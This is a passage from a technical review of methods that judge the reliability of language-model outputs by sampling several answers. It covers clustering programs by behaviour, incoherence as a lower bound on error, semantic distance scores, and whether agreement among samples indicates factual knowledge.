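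*Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (Ravuri and Amarasinghe, 2025) describes a tool that returns a program from the largest cluster if that cluster's share of the samples is above a threshold, and otherwise returns nothing. On LiveCodeBench, with samples from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, the share of returned programs that were wrong fell from about 65% to 2%. A stricter threshold reduced it to zero, but the tool then returned programs for only 15.6% of the problems.

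Ravuri and Amarasinghe call the largest cluster's share of the samples an exact confidence estimate. With enough samples, this share precisely measures how often the model writes a program with that cluster's behaviour. But that frequency need not equal the probability that the behaviour is correct, so behavioural scores need calibrating on labelled examples, as text-based scores do.

### Proving that two programs agree, or testing it

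Strictly speaking, two programs are equivalent if they give the same output on every input. No general method can decide this for all pairs of programs, so researchers use approximations.

*Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Sharma and David, 2025) uses symbolic execution, which runs a program on unknowns instead of particular values. For a single mark *m*, the `>=` program adds one to the count if *m* ≥ 50, and the `>` program does so if *m* > 50. A solver then looks for a value of *m* that satisfies one condition but not the other, and finds 50. The method can therefore directly find a rare input that random testing might miss. But loops and recursion can create an unlimited number of paths through a program, so the search needs a limit.

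Sharma and David used CrossHair, a tool for analysing Python, and gave it ten seconds for each pair of programs. If it found no input on which the two differed, they put the programs in the same cluster. Programs that are hard to analyse may therefore be clustered together only because the search ran out of time. Ravuri and Amarasinghe raise the opposite objection, that symbolic methods compare every step a program takes and so would count a loop and an equivalent recursive function as different. This would be a serious flaw in a strict comparison of steps, but it shouldn't affect a search for an input on which two programs differ.

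In one of Sharma and David's examples, the program has to count the airline passengers over 60. Each passenger's details are packed into a string of 15 characters, with the age in the 12th and 13th. The first three programs from GPT-3.5 all read the age from the right place and fell into one cluster. Three programs from CodeGen, an older model from Salesforce, each read different characters, all wrong, and fell into three clusters.

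The entropy in this example also depends on how the programs are weighted. CodeGen's normalised token probabilities give one of the three wrong programs a weight of 0.9995, so the standard entropy formula would give about 0.005, close to complete certainty. Sharma and David report 7.4 because their printed formula adds up −log of each cluster's probability without multiplying by that probability, so tiny clusters contribute the most. Weighting the three programs equally would give an entropy of 1.10, the highest possible for three programs.

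They tested both ways of weighting on LiveCodeBench, with five samples per problem. For GPT-3.5 on the easy problems, uncertainty had a correlation of −0.56 with the share of tests passed when they weighted programs by length-adjusted probability, and −0.51 when they weighted all programs equally. Kuhn and colleagues' original method for prose, applied to the same programs, had a correlation of −0.04. For CodeGen, the correlations for the two weightings were weaker, at −0.24 and −0.31 respectively. Equal weighting therefore loses little, and it can be used with the many commercial models whose token probabilities are unavailable.

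Sharma and David also used the scores to decide when to withhold a program. They counted a program as correct if it passed more than 90% of its tests, and removed some incorrect programs from the data to make the two groups closer in size. The rule made the right decision in 81.2% of cases with probability weights and 77.8% with equal weights. A rule based on the model's token probabilities was right in only 36.5% of cases. That is a poor baseline, because the better of two simple policies, accepting every program or rejecting every one, would have been right at least half the time.

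Most of the rule's mistakes were withholding correct programs, which it did in 17.5% of cases with probability weights and 20.3% with equal weights. The paper reports that the rule let wrong programs through in 0.01% of cases, which must be a misprint, because one of the 831 LiveCodeBench problems is already 0.12%. For the figures to add up to 100%, the shares would have to be about 1.3% and 1.9%. Those are still low, so the rule suits situations where a wrong program does more damage than no program.

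The alternative to symbolic execution is to run the programs on generated inputs and check whether their outputs match. A common way to generate inputs is fuzzing, which starts from a few valid examples and changes them at random, such as by altering a number or shuffling a list. Half of the inputs Ren and colleagues use are awkward values such as zero, −1 and an empty list, and the other half are typical cases that a language model suggests after reading the task.

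Testing can miss a difference. If two programs disagree on a share δ of inputs, the chance that *m* random inputs all fail to reveal it is

$$(1-\delta)^m$$

A list of ten marks drawn at random from 0 to 100 contains a 50 about 9% of the time. Ten such lists would have a 37% chance of failing to separate `>=` from `>`, and fifty lists would have a 0.7% chance. Any practical number of random tests would miss a difference that appears on only one input in a million. The result of the worked example above therefore depends on the test inputs. If no list contained a 50, the clusters would have sizes nine and one, and the entropy would fall from 0.80 to 0.33.

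Researchers must also decide how to treat programs that don't return an answer. Sharma and David put every invalid program in a cluster of its own. Ren and colleagues count two programs as agreeing on an input if both stop with the same type of error, but never if both run out of time, because an endless loop and a slow calculation look the same from outside. This rule can raise the estimated uncertainty even when the model's approach is correct. In one of their tasks, which asks how many *n*-digit numbers start or end with 1, a model's programs checked every *n*-digit number. The logic was right, but for large *n* every sample timed out, so the method recorded disagreement among programs that were almost the same.

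### Incoherence and the error it proves

The measures so far treat disagreement as a warning sign without saying how much error it implies. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, derived a mathematical link between the two. They define the incoherence of a model on a task as the probability that two independently sampled programs, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, give different outputs on a random input *X*:

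$$I = P\bigl(\pi_1(X) \neq \pi_2(X)\bigr)$$

The error is the probability that one sampled program gives the wrong output on a random input, where *f* is the correct program:

$$E = P\bigl(\pi(X) \neq f(X)\bigr)$$

Their theorem is that incoherence is at most twice the error. If two programs give different outputs on the same input, they cannot both match *f*, so at least one of them is wrong. The probability that at least one is wrong is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities of being wrong. Both programs come from the same model and the same prompt, so each of those probabilities is *E*:

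$$I \le P\bigl(\pi_1(X) \neq f(X)\bigr) + P\bigl(\pi_2(X) \neq f(X)\bigr) = 2E$$

Half of the incoherence is therefore a floor under the error, and nobody needs to know the correct program to calculate it.

In the marks example, suppose that one of ten test lists contains a 50, so the `>=` and `>` programs differ on a tenth of the inputs, and that the program counting marks below 50 differs from all the others on every list. Two programs drawn at random from the ten (possibly the same one twice) then differ on a random list with a probability of

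$$I = 2(0.7 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.1 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.1 \times 1) = 0.208$$

The error must be at least 10.4%. The task requires `>=`, so the two `>` programs are wrong on a tenth of the lists and the last program is wrong on all of them. The actual error is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 12%, slightly above the lower bound.

If all ten programs had used `>`, incoherence would be zero and the error would be 10%. The theorem sets no upper limit on the error, which can take any value even when incoherence is zero. Its lower limit on the error is at most 50%, because incoherence is a probability and cannot exceed 1.

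The proof assumes that each input has exactly one correct output. Valentin and colleagues build this into their definition of the task. Ravuri and Amarasinghe state the same assumption and exclude problems that accept more than one answer, such as a list in any order. The task must also define an answer for every test input. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (He, Sharma and David, 2026) discusses a problem that shows what can happen when it doesn't. The program must replace every digit of each number in a list with that number's largest digit, so that 523 becomes 555, and then add up the results.

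Eight of the ten samples for that problem behaved alike, and the other two crashed on negative numbers because they tried to read the minus sign as a digit. The eight didn't crash, but they would turn −523 into 5,555, which isn't a sensible answer either. They passed all of the benchmark's tests, so the tests probably contain no negative numbers. The fuzzer created a disagreement that had no bearing on whether the programs did what the task required.

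Valentin and colleagues say that their method never produces false positives. Under their assumptions, this is true only if a positive means that the model sometimes gets the task wrong, not that the particular program a user is looking at is wrong. In the marks example, incoherence is above zero even though seven of the ten programs are correct.

They tested the method on 16 models, from Ministral 8B, a small Mistral model, to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. For each task they sampled ten programs and ran them on 1,000 fuzzed inputs. The tasks were 164 from HumanEval and 426 from MBPP, both collections of short Python functions. The table gives the averages over all 16 models.

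| | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 30% | 11% |
| Incoherence | 12% | 6% |
| Tasks with some error on which the samples disagreed | 69% | 66% |
| Error on tasks where incoherence was zero | 19% | 5% |
| Rank correlation between incoherence and error | 0.56 | 0.69 |

Incoherence revealed about two-thirds of the tasks on which a model made any mistake, and sampling more programs raised this share. The paper's abstract describes this as identifying two-thirds of incorrect programs, but the figure is a share of tasks. A task counts as detected if any two samples give different outputs on any input, which doesn't show which program is wrong.

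When the samples showed no disagreement, the error on MBPP was still 19%, more than half of the overall error. On HumanEval it was a little under half. The floor is also far below the true error on average. On MBPP, the floor is 6% (half of 12%), while the actual error is 30%.

Some of the error on MBPP may come from the benchmark itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error there was 30%, slightly higher than the older GPT-4o's 28%, although Gemini did better on HumanEval. Valentin and colleagues compared every program with the benchmark's reference solution on fuzzed inputs. Many MBPP descriptions are short, and where they don't specify how to handle an unusual case, a reasonable program may differ from the reference. The researchers acknowledge that some descriptions may be ambiguous and some reference solutions wrong. So the 19% probably overstates how often all the samples make the same real mistake,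 though nobody has measured by how much.

Incoherence worked better for comparing models than for judging single tasks. Valentin and colleagues ranked the 16 models by the number of tasks with no observed error, and again by the number with no observed disagreement. The two rankings correlated at 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval. Ranking models by disagreement could save much of the work of writing reference solutions for new benchmarks. But if developers competed on such a ranking, a model could rise in it by giving the same answer every time, even if that answer was wrong.

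### Measuring how far apart the behaviours are

Cluster shares alone don't distinguish a slight disagreement from a complete one. He and colleagues therefore measure the distance between clusters. If $o_k(\pi)$ is the outcome of program $\pi$ on input *k*, the distance between clusters *i* and *j* is the average difference over *N* inputs:

$$d_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\delta\bigl(o_k(\pi_i), o_k(\pi_j)\bigr)$$

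Here $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$ are any programs from the two clusters. The difference δ is 0 if both return the same value, and 1 if they return different values or only one crashes. If both crash, δ is 0.8 for different types of error and 0.6 for the same type. It stays above 0 for the same type because two programs may fail in the same way for different reasons.

The first of their two scores, semantic distance entropy (SDE), adds up the distances between all pairs of clusters, weighted by the clusters' shares:

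$$\text{SDE} = \sum_{i<j} p_i\, p_j\, d_{ij}$$

The second, dominant semantic distance entropy (DSDE), measures only the distance from the main output. If $c^*$ is the main output's cluster, then

$$\text{DSDE} = \sum_{i \neq c^*} p_i\, d_{c^*,i}$$

$c^*$ is the cluster that contains the first program sampled, which serves as the main output. It need not be the largest cluster, despite the word "dominant". DSDE is the error that the samples would have if the main output were correct. In the marks example, DSDE is 0.12 if the main output uses `>=`, 0.17 if it uses `>`, and 0.90 if it is the program that counts the marks below 50. SDE is 0.104 in all three cases because it doesn't depend on which program is the main output.

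He and colleagues illustrate the difference with two problems. In both, the samples split eight to two, so the entropy is 0.50. In the problem about replacing digits, the two clusters differed on a tenth of the inputs. The other problem asks how much water is left in a glass and a mug after a series of pourings, and its two clusters differed on every input. Neither cluster was correct. DSDE was 0.02 for the digits problem and 0.80 for the water problem.

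Distance explains only part of that fortyfold gap. In the water problem, the main output was one of the two minority programs. If it had been one of the other eight, the score would have been 0.20. Distance therefore accounts for a factor of ten, and measuring from the main output accounts for the remaining factor of four.

The main test used 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems and four models, with ten samples and only ten test inputs per problem. It measured how well the scores predicted whether the main output would pass all of the benchmark's tests. The table gives the AUROCs and the share of problems each model solved on the first attempt.

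| Model | Solved | DSDE | SDE | Incoherence | HonestCoder | Semantic entropy, judged by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31% | 0.844 | 0.827 | 0.669 | 0.646 | 0.605 |
| GPT-4o mini | 49% | 0.844 | 0.826 | 0.534 | 0.646 | 0.607 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 61% | 0.808 | 0.794 | 0.688 | 0.668 | 0.639 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83% | 0.825 | 0.818 | 0.606 | 0.739 | 0.687 |

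DSDE performed best for all four models, with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.84. It worked about as well for Claude Opus 4.5, by far the strongest of the four, as for the weaker models. Part of the result comes from telling easy problems from hard ones, which is easier than telling right programs from wrong ones of similar difficulty. On medium problems alone, DSDE's AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.76. On easy problems it was 0.48 for Claude, no better than chance, but Claude failed fewer than 5% of those, so that figure depends on only a few failed programs.

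In the first two rows, HonestCoder has the same AUROC to three decimals for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, both overall and at each level of difficulty, and DSDE is 0.8442 for both. Such matches are unlikely for two models of such different ability. Some of the data may have been mixed up between them, so it is safer not to count the two rows as independent evidence.

DSDE's AUROC for GPT-4o mini was lower on other benchmarks, at 0.75 on MBPP and 0.67 on BigCodeBench, whose tasks involve real software libraries and often have several valid outputs. For BigCodeBench, He and colleagues grouped programs by which of the task's stated requirements they met, instead of comparing exact outputs.

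The LiveCodeBench results also relied on the benchmark's own test inputs as a starting point for the fuzzer, and a developer may not have such inputs. When the fuzzer generated inputs from the task description and argument types instead, DSDE's AUROC for GPT-4o mini fell from 0.844 to 0.787. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how DSDE would perform on new code.

### Why incoherence looks weaker than in its own paper

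An AUROC between 0.53 and 0.69 seems hard to reconcile with Valentin and colleagues' results. They asked whether disagreement shows that a model makes mistakes on a task, while He and colleagues asked whether one particular program is correct. Incoherence cannot identify which of two disagreeing programs is wrong, but that doesn't seem to explain the low AUROC, because SDE also treats all samples alike and scored between 0.79 and 0.83. Measuring from the main output added no more than 0.02.

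He and colleagues put the gap down to grading. They describe incoherence as a binary measure, under which two programs either agree or disagree, and say that graded distances capture information it misses. Yet incoherence as Valentin and colleagues define it is already graded. It is the probability of a different output on a random input, so two programs that differ on one input in ten contribute a tenth as much as two that differ on every input. If every difference in outcome has a cost of 1 and matching crashes have a cost of 0, then

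$$I = \sum_i \sum_j p_i\, p_j\, d_{ij} = 2\sum_{i<j} p_i\, p_j\, d_{ij} = 2\,\text{SDE}$$

Under those costs, SDE is exactly half the incoherence, so it equals the lower bound on the error. Halving a score doesn't change how it ranks the programs, so SDE and incoherence should have the same AUROC when they use the same samples and inputs.

The special penalties for crashes are unlikely to explain the gap. Fewer than 30% of inputs led to a crash or other abnormal ending, and fitting the penalties separately for each model changed DSDE's AUROC by at most about 0.01. The number of inputs doesn't explain the gap either. He and colleagues ran incoherence on 1,000 inputs and their own scores on ten, but DSDE's accuracy hardly changed when they tried it with up to 1,000 inputs on a smaller set of problems.

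That leaves the kind of inputs and how He and colleagues implemented the baseline. Valentin and colleagues' fuzzer was built for short Python functions with simple arguments. Many LiveCodeBench problems instead take a block of text in a fixed format, which a random change can easily break. If the baseline also counted any difference on any input as full disagreement, as He and colleagues' description suggests, then with 1,000 partly malformed inputs almost any two independently written programs would disagree. The score would be high for nearly every problem and would barely distinguish one problem from another. This is a guess, since the paper doesn't describe the baseline in enough detail to check. The algebra suggests that incoherence, calculated as defined and on sensible inputs, would do about as well as SDE.

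Grading the distance between programs seems to add little in general. In a separate test of time limits, using GPT-4o mini, He and colleagues list a third score, labelled SE, without defining it. Its AUROC is 0.824, so it can't be the semantic entropy in the table above, whose AUROC is 0.607. It is probably plain entropy over the behavioural clusters, which ignores distance. If so, grading the distance improved the AUROC by only 0.002, from 0.824 to 0.826, whereas running the programs instead of asking a language model whether they were equivalent improved it by more than 0.2.

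Ren and colleagues' method, Code-MUE, takes partial agreement into account in another way. It builds a table *W* in which each entry is the share of test inputs on which two of the *N* samples behave the same, divides the table by *N*, and computes the entropy of its eigenvalues:

$$U = -\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\lambda_k \ln \lambda_k$$

If programs from different clusters never agree on any input, the non-zero eigenvalues are the cluster shares. The split of seven, two and one would then give a score of 0.80 / ln 10, or 0.35. In the marks example, the `>=` and `>` programs agree on nine inputs out of ten, so the method treats them almost as one group and the score falls to 0.20.

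Ren and colleagues tested Code-MUE on eight models and four benchmarks, with 100 samples per task. Its AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.92, and in most of the 32 combinations it was higher than that of measures based on text, embeddings, program length and token probabilities. These figures are not comparable with those of He and colleagues, because Code-MUE had to predict whether any of the 100 samples was correct. None of the competing measures involved running the programs, so the experiment is evidence that comparing behaviour works better than comparing text, but it does not show whether the eigenvalues improve on a simple count of clusters.

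## From agreement to knowledge: the argument and its premises

You can tell whether ten programs agree by running them on the same inputs. Whether their agreement shows that the model knows how to do the task depends on what counts as knowing. Most experiments on this use factual questions, because these usually have one short answer that a researcher can check.

### Three senses of "know"

The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, which company produces the Volvo B58, and measured what the model knew in three ways.

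The first measure was the probability of generating each answer. "BMW" had a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, while "Volvo Buses" did not appear once in 1,000 samples. If knowing means reliably producing the answer, Gemma does not know it. The researchers also showed the model each candidate answer and asked whether it was correct. "Volvo Buses" scored 0.98, but so did the wrong answer "BMW Group", so if knowing means recognising the answer, Gemma only half knows it. Finally, they trained a probe on the model's activations. It gave "Volvo Buses" 0.465, "Volvo" 0.080 and every wrong answer less than 0.07. If knowing means that the activations encode the answer, Gemma knows it.

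Multisampling measures production, and only for the wording of the prompt. On this question, all five samples would be "BMW" about a quarter of the time (0.761<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.26), giving a wrong answer a perfect agreement score. It measures production only partly, because agreement shows how often a model repeats an answer, and someone else has to judge whether the answer is right.

To see how often the three senses come apart, Gekhman and colleagues put about 1,700 questions to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions asked for spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each one, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and paired every right answer with every wrong one. Their measure of knowledge is the share of pairs in which a scoring method *S* puts the right answer *a* above the wrong answer *ã*:

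$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbf{1}[\,S(a) > S(\tilde a)\,]$$

Here Ω is the set of pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The Volvo question has two right answers and four wrong ones, so it has eight pairs. Generation probability orders three of them correctly, compared with five for asking the model and all eight for the probe. Across the whole study, the probe's *K* was on average 40% higher than that of the best method without access to the activations. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B.

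On 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right. The researchers then added the right answer by hand, and on 9% of all questions the probe ranked it above every wrong answer. Some of that may be luck, since a random ranking would put the right answer first one time in five if there were four wrong answers, and about one time in a hundred if there were a hundred. The overall gap in *K* does not depend on these cases, and it was statistically significant for every model and type of question.

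Newer models show a similar gap between storing a fact and producing it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia without looking at activations. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the passage leading up to it. They counted it as known only if most of the model's answers were right on each of four questions, two asking for one end of the fact and two for the other. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig (the Boardwalk club) but not which famous band played its first gig there.

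GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models could recognise answers that they failed to produce. Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had encoded but not directly recalled. Calderon and colleagues therefore suggest that a different prompt may often bring out knowledge that seems inaccessible.

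The claim that activations encode the truth also needs qualification, since Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mostly reflected whether the model was recalling something, whether or not it was true. They blocked the flow of information from the subject of a question to the answer and measured how much the output changed. Some wrong answers depended strongly on the subject. For example, a model that links Barack Obama with Chicago may correctly say that he taught law there and wrongly say that he was born there. In Llama 3 8B, error-detection methods had AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.69 on these wrong answers, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 on wrong answers that depended little on the subject. This problem affects *Inside-Out* less because it compares answers to the same question, but a strong association could still cause a wrong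 answer to rank first.

### The argument

The case for multisampling as a measure of knowledge has three premises:

1. Repeated samples show how the model's probability is spread over possible answers.
2. Where the model has learned what belongs, its probability gathers on one answer.
3. Where it has not learned what belongs, its probability spreads over several answers.

Inferring ignorance from disagreement depends on premise 2. If learning always concentrated probability on one answer, disagreement among samples would prove that the model had not learned. Inferring knowledge from agreement depends on premise 3, since if that premise held, samples from a model that had not learned would never agree.

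In practice both are tendencies. Let π be the share of questions to which the model has learned the answer, *a* the chance that its samples agree when it has, and *b* the chance that they agree when it has not. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{learned} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1-\pi)b}$$

$$P(\text{not learned} \mid \text{disagree}) = \frac{(1-\pi)(1-b)}{(1-\pi)(1-b) + \pi(1-a)}$$

The strict form of premise 2 is *a* = 1, which means disagreement proves ignorance whatever *b* is. The strict form of premise 3 is *b* = 0, which means agreement proves knowledge whatever *a* is. So one inference can hold even if the premise behind the other fails.

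As an invented example, suppose a model has learned 60% of the answers, with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2. If its samples agree, there is an 87% chance that it has learned the answer. If they disagree, there is an 84% chance that it has not. For a stronger model that has learned 95% of the answers, with the same *a* and *b*, agreement raises the chance that it has learned the answer to 99%. But when its samples disagree, there is only a 30% chance that it has not learned the answer, so most of its disagreements would be on answers it has learned.

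The value of *b* may change as models improve. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of the American law school entrance test, the few errors that frontier models made recurred in all five samples. If *b* rose to 0.9 in the example, it would equal *a*, and agreement would carry no information.

"Learned" has two senses here that are easy to confuse. If it means that the model reliably produces the right answer, premise 2 is true by definition, and premise 3 fails whenever a model reliably produces a wrong one. If it means that the activations encode the answer, premise 2 can be false, as it was for the Volvo B58, where the model's probability was concentrated on the wrong answer, BMW.

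### What a few samples show about the distribution

Premise 1 is the safest of the three, since the samples come from the distribution they are meant to reveal. The meaning of that distribution is less obvious. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* that in a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, a token's probability reflects how likely it is to come next in the training data. Such models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, so options they give a 30% probability are right about 30% of the time. Further training can weaken this calibration, and most people use models that have had further training.

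A probability of this kind is the chance that the model writes a given piece of text, and it need not be a degree of belief in what the text says. If a model writes that Vänern is the largest lake in Finland and gave "Finland" 5%, the low probability is a reason to doubt the claim (the lake is in Sweden). If it writes "Sweden has beautiful lakes" and gave "lakes" 5%, the rest may have gone to other true endings, such as "landscapes" and "cities". The samples would then disagree, but not because the model lacked knowledge.

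A handful of samples also gives a rough estimate. If the model produces an answer with probability *p*, the share of *n* samples that contain it has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If an answer has a probability of *p* = 0.6, the standard error of its observed frequency is 0.22 with five samples and 0.05 with a hundred. An answer with a probability of only 0.55 will appear in all five samples 5% of the time.

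The other limitation is that all the samples answer the same prompt, and drawing more of them does not help. *DiverseAgentEntropy* (Feng, Htut and colleagues, 2024) found cases in which a model repeated a wrong answer to the original question but gave the right one when a different question required the same fact, as well as cases of the reverse. Its method has a model write several such questions, gives each to a separate copy of the model, lets copies with different answers interact, and computes the entropy of the final answers, giving less weight to copies that repeatedly change their answers. With Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet, this improved accuracy by 2.5% over methods that only resample the original question, though it requires more computation.

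*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) also found answers that a model gave in more than 80% of samples but failed to back up on neighbouring questions. The answers that held up tended to concern better-known facts. Their median popularity, as rated by another model, was about 7 out of 10, compared with about 4 for the answers that did not hold up.

### Grading facts by sampling

Sampling can measure degrees of knowledge if the right answer is available. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted facts into four grades by how often PaLM 2-S, a Google model, got them right. They asked each question with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For each prompt they took the greedy answer and 16 samples at temperature 0.5, giving 170 outputs per fact.

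The table shows the grades, their shares of the dataset, and the accuracy on test questions after the researchers fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on other facts.

| Grade | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of facts | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Any | 24% | 98.0% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Any | 23% | 67.6% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% | 14.1% |
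| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% | 1.8% |

The grades predicted how the model would do later, so the spread of its answers reflected something fairly durable about what it had learned. But the line between knowing and not knowing is hard to draw. PaLM 2-S counts as knowing 64% of the facts if one right answer in 170 is enough, and 24% if every greedy answer must be right. The 40% in between are a problem for premise 2, because the model had learned something about those facts but did not reliably concentrate its probability on the right answer. For example, when asked for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, it answered Punta Gorda (correct) with some prompts and Belmopan with others.

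The grades count correct answers, not answers that agree. When asked where Benedict is (Hubbard County), the model gave varied answers, including Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, as premise 3 predicts. If all 170 outputs had been Louisiana, the grade would still have been Unknown, but an agreement score would have been perfect. The study therefore supports the link between learning and the distribution of answers, but it does not test whether agreement can serve as a proxy for knowledge when no one has the right answer to check against.

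With fewer than ten prompts, the Unknown grade included more facts that the model could later answer. The researchers also graded facts by recognition, using P(True), the probability that the model calls an answer true, which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022. When the two methods labelled the same number of facts as unknown, the model later answered more of those labelled using P(True). So in this study, having the model produce answers was the better test of which facts it didn't know, although in *Inside-Out* P(True) ranked answers better than generation probability did.

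*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses the same grades and reports a larger share of known facts, with 46.6% HighlyKnown, 32.4% MaybeKnown and 5.3% WeaklyKnown. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the HighlyKnown facts by about 13 percentage points, to 80%, and did more damage to the MaybeKnown ones, so a model apparently loses facts more easily when its samples disagree about them.

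### Patterns among the wrong answers

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, studied how the wrong answers were distributed. They sampled 30 answers at temperature 1 to each question in the trivia dataset TriviaQA and sorted the results into five patterns. They then trained probes to predict each pattern from the activations from the greedy answer. The AUROCs are for four versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

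| Pattern | Rule | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently correct | Right at least half the time | 0.81–0.88 |
| Consistently incorrect | Same wrong answer at least half the time | 0.59–0.67 |
| Two competing answers | A right and a wrong answer at similar rates, at least 5 times each | 0.61–0.68 |
| Many answers | More than 10 different answers | 0.84–0.90 |
| Refusal | No answer at least half the time | 0.85–0.88 |

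Premise 3 fits questions that the model answers in many different ways. It fails on questions where the model keeps giving the same wrong answer, because a vote count would then indicate confidence. Those questions were also the hardest for the probes to identify, which fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that some errors resemble successful recall in the model's internal states. A probe may therefore be weakest where a user of multisampling most needs another check.

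Orgad and colleagues also used a probe, trained to detect errors, to choose among the 30 answers from Mistral 7B Instruct. It barely helped on questions that the model mostly got right. Where the model was mostly wrong, was split between two answers or gave many, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases. (The paper attributes the gain on questions with many answers to the subtype in which the right answer never appears. That must be a slip, because the probe could only choose among the sampled answers.) So a model can know an answer, in the sense of encoding it, even when its samples disagree, since the activations sometimes favoured the right answer when no answer was clearly the most common. The probes transferred poorly to tasks that required other skills, where they rarely did better than token probabilities.

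On average in *Inside-Out*, a vote among 1,000 sampled answers was right on 22.0% of questions, compared with 21.2% for greedy decoding. At least one sampled answer was right on 44.3%. So on about half of the questions where the model produced the right answer, it produced a particular wrong answer more often.

On newer benchmarks, agreement correlates moderately with correctness overall. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) measured the rank correlation between agreement and the correctness of the majority answer in twelve combinations of model and test. The correlation was positive in all twelve but never above 0.6. For the smallest model on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it was 0.21.

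### Does agreement follow how often something appears in the training data?

If agreement comes from learning, it should be higher for things a model has seen often. The most direct evidence is in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025), which repeatedly had a model write out what it knew about a topic, such as ancient Babylon. The similarity between runs rose roughly linearly with an entity's popularity. Even so, exactly the same statement rarely recurred across runs. Popularity is also only a stand-in for frequency in the training data, which most developers keep secret.

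Most other studies link a fact's frequency in the training data to correctness rather than agreement. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed a model through ten stages of training and found that it recalled frequent facts more often. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) used OLMo, a model whose training data are public, and counted how often each person, place or thing appeared. OLMo recognised a fact more readily when the common name came before the rare one. Calderon and colleagues found that rarity harms recall more than storage. Frontier models encoded popular facts only a few percentage points more often than obscure ones, but the gap in recall was often more than 25 points.

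The pattern is similar for code. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024) tested calls to APIs, the functions that a library or service offers to other programs. Models made more mistakes with rare APIs than with common ones. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (2025) tested four small models on 200 snippets from an internal project at Huawei. They got the API wrong in 12.75% of cases when it came from an outside library and in 85.25% when it belonged to the project. The project's own functions were missing from the prompt as well as the training data, though, so a model had little chance of guessing them.

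Medical coding is an exception. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) asked models for the standard code of a medical concept and compared the rate of invented codes with how often the concept occurred in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries. The correlation was close to zero (−0.04). Hospital records are mostly private, so they may be a poor guide to what the models saw in training. Models may also learn little about a disease's code from seeing the disease mentioned many times.

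A subject's frequency in training may even weaken premise 3. Cheang and colleagues used Wikipedia page views to approximate that frequency. A strong but false association caused only about 1% of Llama's wrong answers on the least popular subjects, but about 29% on the most popular. Such errors seem likely to repeat across samples, though the study did not check this because it used one greedy answer per question. If they repeat, agreement on a famous subject deserves less trust than the model's high accuracy on such subjects suggests.

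### Does multisampling do best on code from GitHub?

Gros and Devanbu suggest that multisampling did best on RepoCod because the models trained on GitHub. The studies of APIs offer a possible mechanism. A function in a real project mixes calls to common libraries with calls to the project's own code. If GPT-4o's samples agreed on the library calls and varied on the project's own calls, agreement would separate good lines from bad ones.

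Much of the advantage, however, may come from how often the code needed editing. Neither the calculation that follows nor the rival explanation after it comes from Gros and Devanbu. Imagine a detector that correctly classifies 73% of good tokens and 73% of bad ones on every benchmark, so that its AUROC is always 0.73. With perfect calibration, its Brier skill would still depend on the share of bad tokens:

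| GPT-4o's tokens | Share needing edits | Multisampling: AUROC | Multisampling: skill after scaling | Imaginary detector: skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 2% | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| MBPP+ | 17% | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| LiveCodeBench | 28% | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| RepoCod | 49% | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

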